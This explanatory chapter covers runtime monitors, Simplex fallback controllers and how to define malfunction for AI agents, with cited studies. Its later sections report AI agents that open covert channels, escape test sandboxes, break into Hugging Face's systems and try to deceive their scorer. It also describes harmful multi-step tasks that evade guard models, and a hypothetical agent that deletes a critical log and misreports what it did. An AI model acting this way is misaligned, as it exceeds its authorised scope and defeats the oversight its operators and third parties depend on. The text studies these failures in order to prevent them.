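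Schneider and colleagues also suggest certificates that use probabilities instead of yes-or-no conditions. These could make better use of a partner whose speed error is probably, but not certainly, below 2 km/h. They would not help with a kind of cooperation that has no entry. For that, the vehicles need a rule that works without knowing the partner, such as reversing out of the street after two minutes without progress.

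## Building runtime monitors and fallback responses

A runtime monitor observes a system in operation and reports or acts when a stated condition no longer holds. The rule of reversing out of a narrow street after two minutes without progress is a simple example. The monitor measures the distance travelled and checks that the vehicle makes some progress every two minutes. If it does not, the monitor triggers the fallback action, which is to reverse. A monitor can take minutes to detect a deadlock, but it must respond to a pedestrian in the lane in less than a second.

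### From an entry to a monitor

One entry in the list of critical combinations describes a dry road on which the faster delivery vehicle holds 10 m/s while a person stands in its lane 20 m ahead. To turn this entry into a monitor, engineers need signals the vehicle can measure, and here the gap, speed and brake pressure are enough. The gap should preferably come from radar, because the planner already relies on the camera. The vehicle cannot measure the road's grip, so engineers assume the 5 m/s² of braking given in the entry.

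Next the engineers state the condition for an alarm. The stopping distance of 15 m assumes that the vehicle holds its speed during its reaction time of 0.5 s. But the monitor has to work when the planner is wrong, so the engineers can't assume a steady speed. If the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and the planner accelerates it at 1 m/s² during that half second, it needs 16.2 m to stop. The alarm condition at 10 m/s is therefore "gap below 16.2 m and brakes not fully applied".

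The vehicle covers the distance from 20 m to 16.2 m in just under 0.4 s, and the planner can still brake during this time. Radar sometimes reports objects that do not exist, so the engineers may want three consecutive readings, 0.1 s apart, before the monitor acts. The two extra readings take 0.2 s and raise the threshold to 18.7 m. This leaves the planner little more than 0.1 s, and the monitor will often override the planner just as it is about to brake.

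Full braking as a fallback response protects the pedestrian but may endanger a cyclist close behind. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² would be safer for the cyclist, but the vehicle would take 30 m to stop. It would protect the pedestrian only if the monitor detected them from more than 30 m away.

### Rules at several levels

The simplest monitors compare behaviour with a rule. Aniculăesei (2024), in *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems*, describes one for a service robot that drives along a corridor divided into lanes. The robot must stand still whenever an obstacle is in its lane and within one unit of distance. At every step, and for every obstacle in view, the monitor evaluates

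¬(p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ p₃) ∨ p₄

Here p₁ means that the robot and the obstacle share a lane, p₂ that the obstacle is at most one unit behind, p₃ that it is at most one unit ahead, and p₄ that the robot's speed is zero. The formula is false only if the obstacle is that close and the robot is moving. Testers can use it to judge every run clearly, but a violation comes too late to trigger a fallback, because a moving robot one unit away from an obstacle is about to hit it.

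Rules about a system's internal parts can give earlier warning. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) derived such rules from an STPA of an emergency braking system. Radar and a camera measure the distance and relative speed of the most important object ahead. The brake controller warns the driver, then brakes partially in two stages, then brakes fully. It also sends a status signal to the speed controller, which must release the throttle while the car is braking.

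In one loss scenario from Gautham and colleagues, the car brakes and accelerates at the same time. This could happen because the speed controller ignores the status signal, the signal arrives late, or the brake controller fails to update it. The researchers turned each cause into a condition that a monitor can check where that cause would arise. They distinguish three levels of monitor. Data monitors check the readings and signals that enter or leave a controller, network monitors check the messages between components, and functional monitors check whether a controller responds correctly to its inputs.

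They then injected two faults into a simulated car. In the first run, the brake controller braked but sent a wrong status, so the speed controller kept the throttle open. After 4 s the distance to the object ahead had fallen to 1.9 m, below the safe minimum of 2.4 m. In the second run, a malicious device on the car's internal network sent extra messages, which delayed the distance and speed readings sent to the brake controller.

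| Monitor | Condition it checks | Wrong status | Delayed readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional, at the brake controller | Hard deceleration requires a non-zero status; speed must fall if a collision would come before the car can stop | Detected | Detected, but later than by the network monitor |
| Functional, at the speed controller | A non-zero status requires a released throttle | Missed | No result reported |
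| Network | Messages arrive within a set interval | Missed | Detected first |

The monitor at the speed controller did not detect that the status was wrong because it relies on that status, and a status of zero is consistent with an open throttle. The monitor at the brake controller compares the status with the car's actual deceleration, which the fault had not corrupted.

Gautham and colleagues write that the monitor detected the wrong status "much earlier" than the hazard occurred, and that the network monitor was also "much earlier" than the functional one, but they do not give either lead in seconds. Both faults were types the monitors were designed to catch, and the paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The experiments are a good argument for placing monitors at several levels, but they do not show how such monitors would perform on faults that the STPA had missed.

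### Assumptions about the surroundings

A system can also become unsafe without any internal fault, because its surroundings differ from what the designers assumed. Aniculăesei's robot decides when to brake on the assumption that no obstacle moves faster than 2 units per step. Model checking confirmed that the robot obeys its rule under this assumption. The assumption monitor compares the highest speed that the robot has observed with the assumed maximum:

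highest observed speed ≤ 2

In a worked example, an obstacle in the neighbouring lane moves at speed 3 and sets off the alarm. The robot starts braking immediately, although that obstacle is not in its way. One step later, an obstacle in the robot's own lane speeds up too, but the robot stops before the obstacle reaches it. In a second version, the robot ignores the alarm for one step and brakes only when the obstacle in its own lane comes within the calculated braking distance. The robot is still moving when they meet, even though the obstacle has slowed down.

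The monitor warned early because a harmless obstacle happened to break the assumption first. It would have given less notice if the first fast obstacle had been the one in the robot's lane.

Aniculăesei also describes a trial on a hospital ward in Stuttgart, where project staff played the nurses and visitors. The trial covered nine combinations of sensor range and obstacle speed, with ten runs each. The robot never broke its safety rule in the one combination where the obstacles kept to the assumed maximum speed. The obstacles exceeded that speed in the other eight, and the robot broke the rule in all of these except the one with the longest sensor range. A false assumption is therefore a reason for caution but does not mean that an accident is about to happen. Ten runs per combination are too few to rule out rare violations.

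Engineers have to decide when such an alarm should end. The formula uses the highest speed observed since the robot started, so one fast trolley in the morning would keep the alarm on all day. In the worked example, the alarm ends once the fast obstacles have passed, which is more practical but assumes that the next visitor will be slower.

### Situations already verified

A monitor can check whether engineers have already tested the present situation, instead of checking assumptions one by one. Mauritz (2019), in *Engineering of Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this with a lane-change assistant for motorways. Exact positions and speeds never repeat, so the monitor converts each moment into an abstract description, using terms from the assistant's requirements. During simulated tests, it stores the descriptions of moments when the assistant behaved correctly. On the road, it checks whether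 the current description is among them.

The store initially held 77 descriptions from 16 successful tests. They matched 12% to 17% of the moments in simulations with random traffic. They matched only 1.57% of a recorded drive on one German motorway and 0.68% on another, busier one, so a car that stopped whenever it met an untested situation would hardly have moved.

Mauritz uses the unmatched situations mainly to improve the tests. Seven new tests, modelled on the recording from the busier motorway, enlarged the store to 369 descriptions and raised the match for that recording to 10.37%. This figure is inflated because the tests came from the same recording. The assistant also failed three of the seven tests, but Mauritz included the descriptions from those three anyway because there were so few tests. New situations became less frequent as the drives went on, so Mauritz suspected that tests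 could eventually cover much of motorway driving. City streets would probably keep producing new situations.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A neural network may work well on images like those it was trained on and fail on others. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes monitors that check for "out-of-distribution" inputs, meaning inputs that are not similar enough to the training data.

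The network's own confidence is an unreliable measure for a runtime monitor, although most networks already report it. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring object detectors, points out that detectors are known to make wrong predictions with high confidence. If a detector misses a pedestrian completely, there may also be no detection to attach a confidence to.

Some monitors therefore use activations, the numbers that each layer inside a network produces. Engineers can record the activations for many training images of, say, pedestrians, and fit a bell curve to them. If an activation is usually around 5 and rarely differs from that by more than 1, a value of 9 suggests that the image is unlike the pedestrians in the training data. Real monitors combine many activations into one measure of distance from the training data and raise an alarm above a chosen threshold. *TRIM* reports that for detectors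 using lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, the early layers are more informative than the last one.

An unfamiliar input can be harmless. A network may still recognise a person in a carnival costume, even if they look like nothing in the training data. The network can also make the reverse error, which is worse, and misread an image that looks ordinary.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor that watched a neural network for failures the system itself gave no sign of. The monitor detected 29 of 31 such failures (93.5%) and raised no false alarms in 100 scenarios of normal driving. Both samples are small, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 99%, and the paper itself gives an upper limit of 3.6% for the false alarm rate.

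The other evaluation, *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), is less encouraging. It examines a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. On a test set of 91 safe and 9 unsafe cases, existing safety monitors, which ignore the written reasoning, flagged between none and four of the unsafe cases. The paper proposes checking whether the planned path matches the reasoning, and finds that a mismatch is a useful warning when the reasoning is reliable. With only nine unsafe cases, each detection changes the detection rate by 11 percentage points.

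### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with excellent test results can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose that one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous moments and raises a false alarm in 1% of the safe ones. A million moments then divide as follows:

| | Dangerous moments | Safe moments |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
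| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

About 1 in 100 of the alarms are real (99 of 10,098). If a moment lasts one second, the vehicle has a false alarm roughly every 100 seconds. A delivery vehicle that made an emergency stop each time would be useless and would probably cause accidents behind it.

Catching the last 1% of dangerous moments would barely change this ratio, but reducing false alarms would improve it much more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones, so about half of all alarms would be real. However, by the rule of three for events that have not yet happened, engineers would need about 30,000 independent safe moments without a false alarm to support a claim that the rate is that low.

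Another option is to act only when two monitors both raise an alarm. If each has the rates above and their errors are independent, both will flag 98% of the dangerous moments and 0.01% of the safe ones. Again, about half of the joint alarms would be real. The improvement shrinks if the same things, such as reflections from a wet road, confuse both monitors.

The engineers can also choose a response that does little harm when the alarm is false. If 1 alarm in 100 is real, an intervention is worthwhile when its benefit in that one case outweighs the total harm it does in the 99 false alarms. Slowing from 10 to 8 m/s for a few seconds may well pass this test, but an emergency stop with a cyclist behind may not.

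Some false alarms come from badly written rules and would persist with perfect sensors. Mauritz's lane-change assistant was required to prevent lane changes when the car was more than 0.4 m from the centre of its lane. Every car that changes lanes moves further than that from the centre, so the monitor initially judged every lane change unsafe. After Mauritz corrected the rule, the monitor still failed 8 of the 24 original tests. Mauritz attributes three of these to real faults in the assistant. In another three, the monitor had no data on the position of motorway exits, and in the remaining two it treated unknown lane markings as forbidden to cross, while the assistant treated them as absent.

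### Handing control to a simpler controller

An alarm is of little use unless something trustworthy can take over. Proving that a neural network will always behave safely is rarely possible. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) explains that such networks often have no formal specification to check against, that they are too large for verification methods to handle, and that failures are too easy to find for anyone to believe in a perfect network. The paper proposes statistical guarantees instead, such as a limit on the probability that the network fails on a random input. Like the bound on injuries from a fleet's log, such a limit holds only for the mixture of conditions in which engineers measured it.

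The Simplex architecture avoids the need to prove that a complex controller is safe. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first proposed it as a safe way to test new controllers and to update control software while a system was running. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches control between them. Safety engineers also call a monitor that can overrule the main controller a "safety supervisor".

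The proof concerns the states from which the simple controller can always keep the system out of danger. Let R be the set of these recoverable states. At each check, the monitor works out every state that the system could reach before the monitor can next intervene, whatever the complex controller does. It leaves the complex controller in charge only if all those states belong to R. The argument is then short:

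1. The system starts in R.
2. If it is in R at one check and the complex controller stays in charge, it will still be in R at the next.
3. If the monitor switches instead, the simple controller takes over in a recoverable state and keeps the system safe.

This argument does not depend on the quality of the complex controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this separation as particularly suitable for large AI models, because they can contribute to a system's behaviour without every safety claim depending on their correctness.

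For the delivery vehicle, the simple controller might do nothing but brake at 5 m/s². The same reasoning then gives the threshold of 16.2 m, which allows for the worst the planner can do before the brakes act. The vehicle will stop in time for a stationary person however badly the planner performs. But the proof assumes that the radar measures the gap correctly, that the person was visible from far enough away, and that the road allows braking at 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 2.5 m/s², the vehicle would need about 27 m to stop, so it would hit the person even though the monitor switched as designed. Assumption monitors therefore complement Simplex well, because they can check the conditions on which the proof depends.

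In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that Simplex can give the complex controller only as much freedom as the trusted controller's certified safe region allows. If engineers can certify only a small region, the monitor will often switch to the trusted controller. They instead use several trusted controllers and compute their safe regions at runtime to suit the context. In path-tracking tests on mobile robots, they report that this method maintained safety when they injected faults and protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

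Handing control back also requires care. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable. If the delivery vehicle did this as soon as the gap exceeded the threshold, the planner might accelerate and trigger the brakes again, repeatedly. Requiring a larger gap for handing control back than for taking it over prevents most of this switching. A safety filter, an alternative to Simplex, continually corrects the main controller's commands instead of replacing the controller. However, Jäger and colleagues note that such filters can also cause rapid back-and-forth corrections.

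### When the monitor fails

A monitor can detect a malfunction correctly but too late for the fallback response to work. Checking *Drive the Thoughts*'s driving model with simple rules takes about 2 ms per plan, but these rules were among the least accurate monitors in the comparison. Some of the monitors that use a language model as a judge give about ten verdicts per second. At 10 m/s, the delivery vehicle travels a metre while it waits for such a verdict, which is acceptable if the engineers allowed for that distance when they set the threshold. A monitor can gain time by predicting what will happen next. The survey of unfamiliar inputs describes one for an autonomous ship that predicts the ship's next state and checks whether that state would be unfamiliar. However, a wrong prediction can cause a false alarm.

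Errors that the monitor shares with the monitored system are harder to deal with. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that running several copies of a learned component offers little protection against design faults, because every copy contains the same faults. Even different sensors share some weaknesses. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1 pedestrian in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 1 case in 10,000. If half of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the radar miss, such as a parked van in front of the pedestrian, both miss at least 1 pedestrian in 200. An engineer who multiplied the two rates would underestimate how often both sensors fail together by a factor of at least 50.

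Monitors can also miss dangers because nobody listed them. Rule and assumption monitors check only the rules somebody wrote down and the assumptions somebody noticed making. Monitors for unfamiliar situations and inputs should do better, since they can react to a fire hose even if nobody thought of fire hoses, but only if the hose affects something they monitor. If the abstract descriptions in a monitor like Mauritz's have no term for objects lying on the road, a street with a hose across it gets the same description as an empty street, which engineers have already tested, so the monitor doesn't flag it as unfamiliar.

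Mauritz proposes a check for this problem. If the assistant behaves wrongly in a situation that matches a successful test, the description must have left out something important. This never happened in the case study, but only about 170 moments of the recorded drives matched a test. The monitor also assessed the assistant's behaviour using the same abstract descriptions, so it could not have detected a mistake involving something they leave out.

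### When the fallback is unsafe

The fallback itself may be dangerous in the situation at hand, as when a robotaxi stops safely but blocks a fire engine. Wolf (2024), in *Ensuring Safe Autonomy*, describes two more cases. In the first, a car follows another vehicle at the minimum distance that the RSS rules require. The vehicle in front changes lanes at the last moment, revealing a broken-down lorry. With the reaction time and braking rates from the earlier RSS example, a car at 100 km/h would be following at about 46 m but would need 94 m to stop. If the vehicle in front is 5 m long and swerves 10 m before the lorry, the car has only 61 m, so braking is still the correct response to the alarm but no longer prevents the crash.

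In the second case, an off-road vehicle is climbing a slope when its sensors detect an obstacle. The collision-avoidance system slows the vehicle, which loses its grip, starts to slide and may roll over. Wolf notes that an expert driver might accept hitting the obstacle and bring the vehicle to a safe state later, where the terrain allows it.

Wolf argues that filling these gaps in the specification with two more rules would not be enough, because circumstances and technology keep changing and engineers would always need to add more special cases. Wolf instead proposes letting the vehicle choose its response using dynamic risk assessment, but does not test this approach. A fallback that weighs several risks is also no longer the simple controller on which the Simplex proof relies. A small set of certified fallbacks, as in Jäger and colleagues' work, may be a reasonable compromise. The vehicle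 then only has to choose between responses that engineers have already analysed, although it can still choose the wrong one.

Engineers can analyse a fallback, such as stopping in the lane, like any other behaviour, by pairing it with the situations in their list of critical combinations. The delivery vehicle's table pairs each deviation with 180 situations, so each fallback adds another 180 combinations. Stopping in the lane is dangerous when an emergency vehicle is behind, and pulling over is dangerous when a cyclist is alongside. If both are present, neither fallback is acceptable, so the monitor has to act earlier, while the vehicle can still slow down and let the cyclist pass before it pulls over.

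## Defining malfunction for general-purpose AI agents

The delivery vehicle's makers can describe its surroundings with 180 combinations of road user, street layout, weather and visibility because the vehicle only drives. Suppose the same company also uses a general-purpose AI agent in its office. An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to read files, run programs, send emails or browse the web. This one answers complaints and books repairs. One day a manager asks it to free up space on the file server, and it deletes 400 gigabytes of old recordings, including the only copy of the vehicles' log of unexpected events.

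Every command worked and the server now has plenty of space, yet most people would say something went wrong. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) take the usual definition of reliability from an ISO standard, as an item's ability to "perform a required function" under given conditions and for a stated period. An agent has no single required function, because each request gives it a new one. For agents, Xing and Lin widen the term to include reasoning, planning, goal alignment and safe adaptation. This fairly describes what people want, but a tester can't measure goal alignment the way they would measure brake pressure.

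General-purpose agents also lack the "given conditions". A vehicle's operational design domain can exclude snow, but an agent with a web browser may come across almost any text, program or account. The effect of its actions also depends on permissions and context. Deleting a file is serious only if there is no backup, and an agent becomes more dangerous when its account gains access to a second server. An analyst therefore can't judge how serious a deletion is without knowing which file was deleted, what the account can access and whether a backup exists.

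### An agent inside an AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to an agent that helps with research inside an AI company. The agent can run experiments, change internal code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The company's safeguards include a weaker, trusted model, a second copy of the agent that checks the first, automated code review and a human auditor.

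Mylius lists six losses and follows one of them, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property. A threat model supplies 18 hazards, and the analysis concentrates on the first, that the agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders. Mylius then maps who gives commands to whom, asks when each command could be unsafe, and picks out four cases for closer study:

- The developers delay shutting the agent down after an attempt to send data out.
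- A reset of the agent's memory leaves some of it intact.
- The human auditor passes a malicious piece of work as trustworthy.
- The agent uses file storage to carry information past a memory reset.

Only the last of these is an action by the agent. The others involve people and ordinary software, so a test of the model alone would miss them. From one worked example, Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may overlook. Mylius also notes that AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops and expert forecasting but no systematic method, and cites a pilot study at Google on service reliability. In that study, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and fixing them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

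The analysis depends on the company to specify which data are sensitive and which transfers it has authorised. All six losses are losses to the company, although Mylius notes that a full analysis might include losses to others, such as damage to national security. The present analysis also covers only the deployment phase.

### Loss of control

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, analysed a more general system, a single control loop. A controller sends commands through an actuator to a process, and a sensor returns feedback to the controller. For each part of the loop, they collected prompts about AI to help analysts find ways control could fail. They tried the prompts on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

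In the office, the manager is the controller, the agent is the process, and the agent's summary of its work is the sensor. If the summary reads "400 GB freed" and omits the log, the manager has a false picture of the server and no reason to intervene, even though nothing in the loop has broken. Barrett and colleagues stress that an AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard.

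People disagree about what loss of control is. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, uses a stricter definition, under which there must be "no clear path to regaining control". An agent that ignores instructions for a weekend could meet the first definition but not the second. Some researchers count loss of control as a harm in itself, while others regard it as a hazardous state that may lead to harm.

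Barrett and colleagues do not settle these disputes. They leave out alignment (whether a model's goals match what people want), and they do not yet fully cover multi-agent systems, systems that modify their own training, or systems without a single controller.

### Groups of agents

Several agents are the subject of Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. The systems they consider belong to one organisation, which configures every agent. For example, a personnel agent that processes a new employee might have to coordinate with agents that set up computer access and pay. They identify six ways in which such a group can fail:

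| Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's mistake spreads and grows as others build on it |
| Communication failure | Agents misread one another, lose information or talk in circles |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same input |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent works from wrong assumptions about what another knows or wants |
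| Mixed motives | Each agent pursues a reasonable goal and the group does badly |

The last row describes the two delivery vehicles in the narrow street. Reid and colleagues recommend estimating how likely each failure is by combining simulation, operating records, comparison with a baseline and deliberate attempts to provoke failures, while increasing exposure to real consequences in stages.

Reid and colleagues deliberately stop before deciding whether a risk is acceptable, because that depends on what the organisation uses the agents for. A failure mode alone is therefore not yet a malfunction in any useful sense. For example, two agents show the same conformity bias whether they confirm each other's mistake about the canteen menu or about the payroll. Reid and colleagues also concentrate more on unreliable agents than on capable and deceptive ones. Xing and Lin's list of harmful group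 behaviour includes the opposite problem, "unintended cooperation", in which agents work together well on something nobody wanted.

### Hazards with a minimum size

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to write safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) surveyed the literature, compared it with older industries' established methods for finding hazards and reducing risk, and drafted part of a safety case. They found that AI developers mostly write their safety cases after a model is finished, and argue in them that tests revealed no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine's safety case also has to show how engineers made the engine safe during design.

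Feakins and colleagues also found a problem with hazards. One influential proposal counts only catastrophic harm, which it describes as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether goal misspecification, where developers give a system the wrong objective, then becomes a hazardous event only when the expected damage reaches billions, or only when the system is superintelligent and scheming, and who decides this.

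If a hazard is a potential source of harm, a wrong objective is a hazard whether it could lead an agent to delete a company's log files or to cut off a city's power. The size of the damage is a matter of severity, which ISO 26262 rates separately. A company may still work on the most severe cases first, but it should not record the others as free of hazards.

Feakins and colleagues still use the threshold they question, since the top claim in their example is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They also list a model's capability in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters as one of two "hazardous events", but the event would be somebody obtaining usable help from the model. They leave open which hazards developers must include, and note that the field has no standards from which to derive safety requirements.

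### Four candidate yardsticks

None of the four analyses supplies a test for a particular action, such as deleting the log. There are at least four candidates.

The user's instruction is the closest equivalent to design intent. But instructions are often incomplete or contradictory, and Xing and Lin warn that an agent may follow them literally and do something the user did not want. A user can also ask for something harmful.

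The developer's written policy applies to every user and can cover general dangers, for example by requiring the agent to ask before it permanently deletes anything. But the developer can't know which files matter to a particular user, such as a parcel company.

Authorised scope means the actions, data and systems that someone with the authority to decide has allowed for the task. It is narrower than technical permission. The agent had technical permission to delete the log, but the manager may have had no authority to discard safety records.

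People ultimately care about the harm caused, but it becomes clear late and depends on luck. If an agent deletes a log and a colleague happens to have a copy, the deletion does no harm.

Two variations on the office example help distinguish the yardsticks. In one, the agent finds and merges thousands of duplicate videos, which nobody had thought of doing. In the other, it finds a colleague's password in a document and uses it to move the recordings to another department's server, where they are safe.

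| Yardstick | Deletes the only log | Merges duplicates | Uses a colleague's password |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | Acceptable: the space is free | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Developer's policy | Unacceptable if it requires asking before permanent deletion | Acceptable | Unacceptable if it forbids using passwords found by chance |
| Authorised scope | Unacceptable if the manager could not authorise it | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
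| Harm caused | Unacceptable if nobody has a copy | Acceptable | Acceptable so far |

The merged duplicates surprised everybody but pass every test. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an unexpected strategy need not produce an unacceptable outcome. It may meet the intended requirements, or it may exploit something the designers forgot to forbid. A monitor that only detects unusual behaviour cannot distinguish the two cases.

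Sienicki and Sienicki also state when a specification is defective. Let Π be the set of strategies available to the agent, Π_H the acceptable ones, and G_S(π) the score that the specification gives to strategy π. The specification has a possible defect if

argmax G_S(π) ⊄ Π_H,

which means that at least one of the highest-scoring strategies is unacceptable. If the agent's score is the number of gigabytes freed, erasing the whole server gets the highest score, so the defect is obvious. This does not predict that the agent will erase the server, because permissions may prevent it or the agent may not maximise its score.

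If a score differs from people's real evaluation by at most ε for every available strategy, the highest-scoring strategy is at most 2ε worse than the best one. On a scale of 100, for example, an error of up to 3 points leads to a loss of at most 6. But this guarantee requires the error bound to hold for every strategy, and the manager can check only the strategies that come to mind. The score might be accurate to within 3 points for deleting old holiday photos but wrong by 90 for deleting the log.

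Authorised scope is probably the best of the four for judging an agent while it works. Someone can define the scope by specifying where the agent may act and on what, without foreseeing its strategy, and a violation is visible before any damage occurs. But someone has to write the scope down, and a series of actions within it can still do harm.

### Steps that are harmless one at a time

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a test for such series in *AgentHazard*. They selected its 2,653 tasks from more than 8,000 candidates by running them, having language models judge them and reviewing them by hand. Each task hides a harmful aim in ordinary-looking work such as debugging or maintenance, so each step seems reasonable but completing the task causes harm. The tasks cover ten kinds of harm, including data theft and file destruction, and ten ways of disguising the aim.

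The team ran mostly open models in three agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and passes on its commands. Another language model judged that the agents had carried out the harmful aim in about 20% to 90% of the tasks, depending on the model and framework. The framework made such a large difference that a safety claim about the model alone would mean little. Kimi-K2 completed 24.6% of the harmful tasks in Claude Code, 71.1% in OpenClaw and 90.0% in IFlow.

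Feng and colleagues also gave the task descriptions to four guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. None flagged even 5% of the tasks when shown only the first step, and the best flagged 27% when shown all the steps. Agents' harmful behaviour increased as the tasks went on. With one model in OpenClaw, the judge found harm in 30% of tasks after the first step and 68% after the third.

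The judge already found harm in 23% to 34% of tasks after one step, depending on the framework, so some first steps were less innocent than the guard models' results suggest. Two sets of results for the same model in Claude Code also differ, at 57.8% and 43.0%, although both cover all the steps. Every task has a harmful aim built in, so the benchmark measures how well agents resist misuse, not how often they would combine harmless steps into a harmful result during honest work.

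Unlike a guard model that reads the task in advance, the monitor in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) checks each action. It follows rules written by people, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to delete a file, and the file is outside the project folder, the monitor asks the user. The monitor prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that write and run code, and all hazardous actions in tests with simulated household robots, with delays of milliseconds. When a language model wrote the rules for the robots instead, about 96% of what they flagged was hazardous, but they caught only about 71% of the hazards. The rule in the example would have saved the log, but it would not stop a harmful series of edits inside the project folder. To stop those, a rule has to consider the agent's earlier actions as well as its next one.

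### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran the tests in isolated environments, with fewer safeguards than its products have. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Agents working on such tasks found ways to leave messages for one another, reach the internet and enter systems unrelated to the test.

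Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour separately in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They count about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that took part in the attack. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. ("Wanted" summarises what the agents wrote while working, and need not imply a human kind of motive.) The agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but it did not, so the attack gained them nothing.

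The yardsticks give fairly clear results:

- **Instruction:** The agents broke it, because the task was to attack a designated program. But many of them had a task with no legitimate solution, so they could not have fulfilled it either.
- **Written policy:** The result depends on which rules applied during testing. OpenAI had left out the instructions and controls that its products use. In a later experiment, adding the product's instructions and surrounding software made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.
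- **Authorised scope:** The agents clearly exceeded it, and had done so long before the attack. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May and the first unintended internet access from 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in.
- **Harm caused:** This test gives a result from 4 July, more than five weeks after the first unintended internet access, when the agents' activity put one of OpenAI's internal services out of action. They began entering other companies' systems on 9 July.

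Checking the agents' actions against their authorised scope would thus have given the earliest warning. Some agents made this check themselves. One wrote that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope", and others declined to take part. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code, but continued after a different agent posted the word "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A usable definition of scope therefore has to state who can extend it, and in this case other agents should not have been able to.

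#### Malfunction, specification gap or failure of containment

OpenAI reports that attempts to cheat became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. Under ISO 26262's definition, this behaviour counts as malfunctioning because it was unintended, even if no part was faulty. In the vocabulary of ISO 21448, it looks more like an insufficiency triggered by an impossible task.

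The specification also had a gap, which Sienicki and Sienicki's condition describes well. If a pass scores 1, anything else scores 0 and a task has no legitimate solution, then every strategy that earns the highest score is unacceptable. During the incident, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from the 198 unsolved ones. OpenAI has since changed the score by rewarding models in training for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely. But the gap can't be the whole explanation, because many agents wrote that what they were doing was out of bounds and carried on.

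Containment also failed. The isolated environments had unknown weaknesses, and OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests. OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. An internal team had noticed signs of trouble (messages and internet access) in late May, and according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company failed to act on several warnings. An alarm from OpenAI's security monitoring led to the discovery on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

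The incident was unwanted behaviour if the system under analysis is the model, a gap in the specification if it is the test, and a failure of containment if it is the company. The model's behaviour deserves the most weight, because with better isolation Hugging Face would have been protected, but the agents would still have cheated and recruited one another. However, treating the incident only as a malfunction of the model would have left the impossible tasks and the unmonitored tests in place.

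Ten months earlier, Mylius' analysis had listed an agent creating unauthorised communication channels as a hazard and a late shutdown as an unsafe command. The list was reasonable, but it covered an agent in use, and this incident happened during training and testing. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

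The evidence about causes comes mainly from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and mostly studied the week of 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not include the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's planned remedies, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to determine whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would reliably address it.

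### "Malfunction" in law and policy

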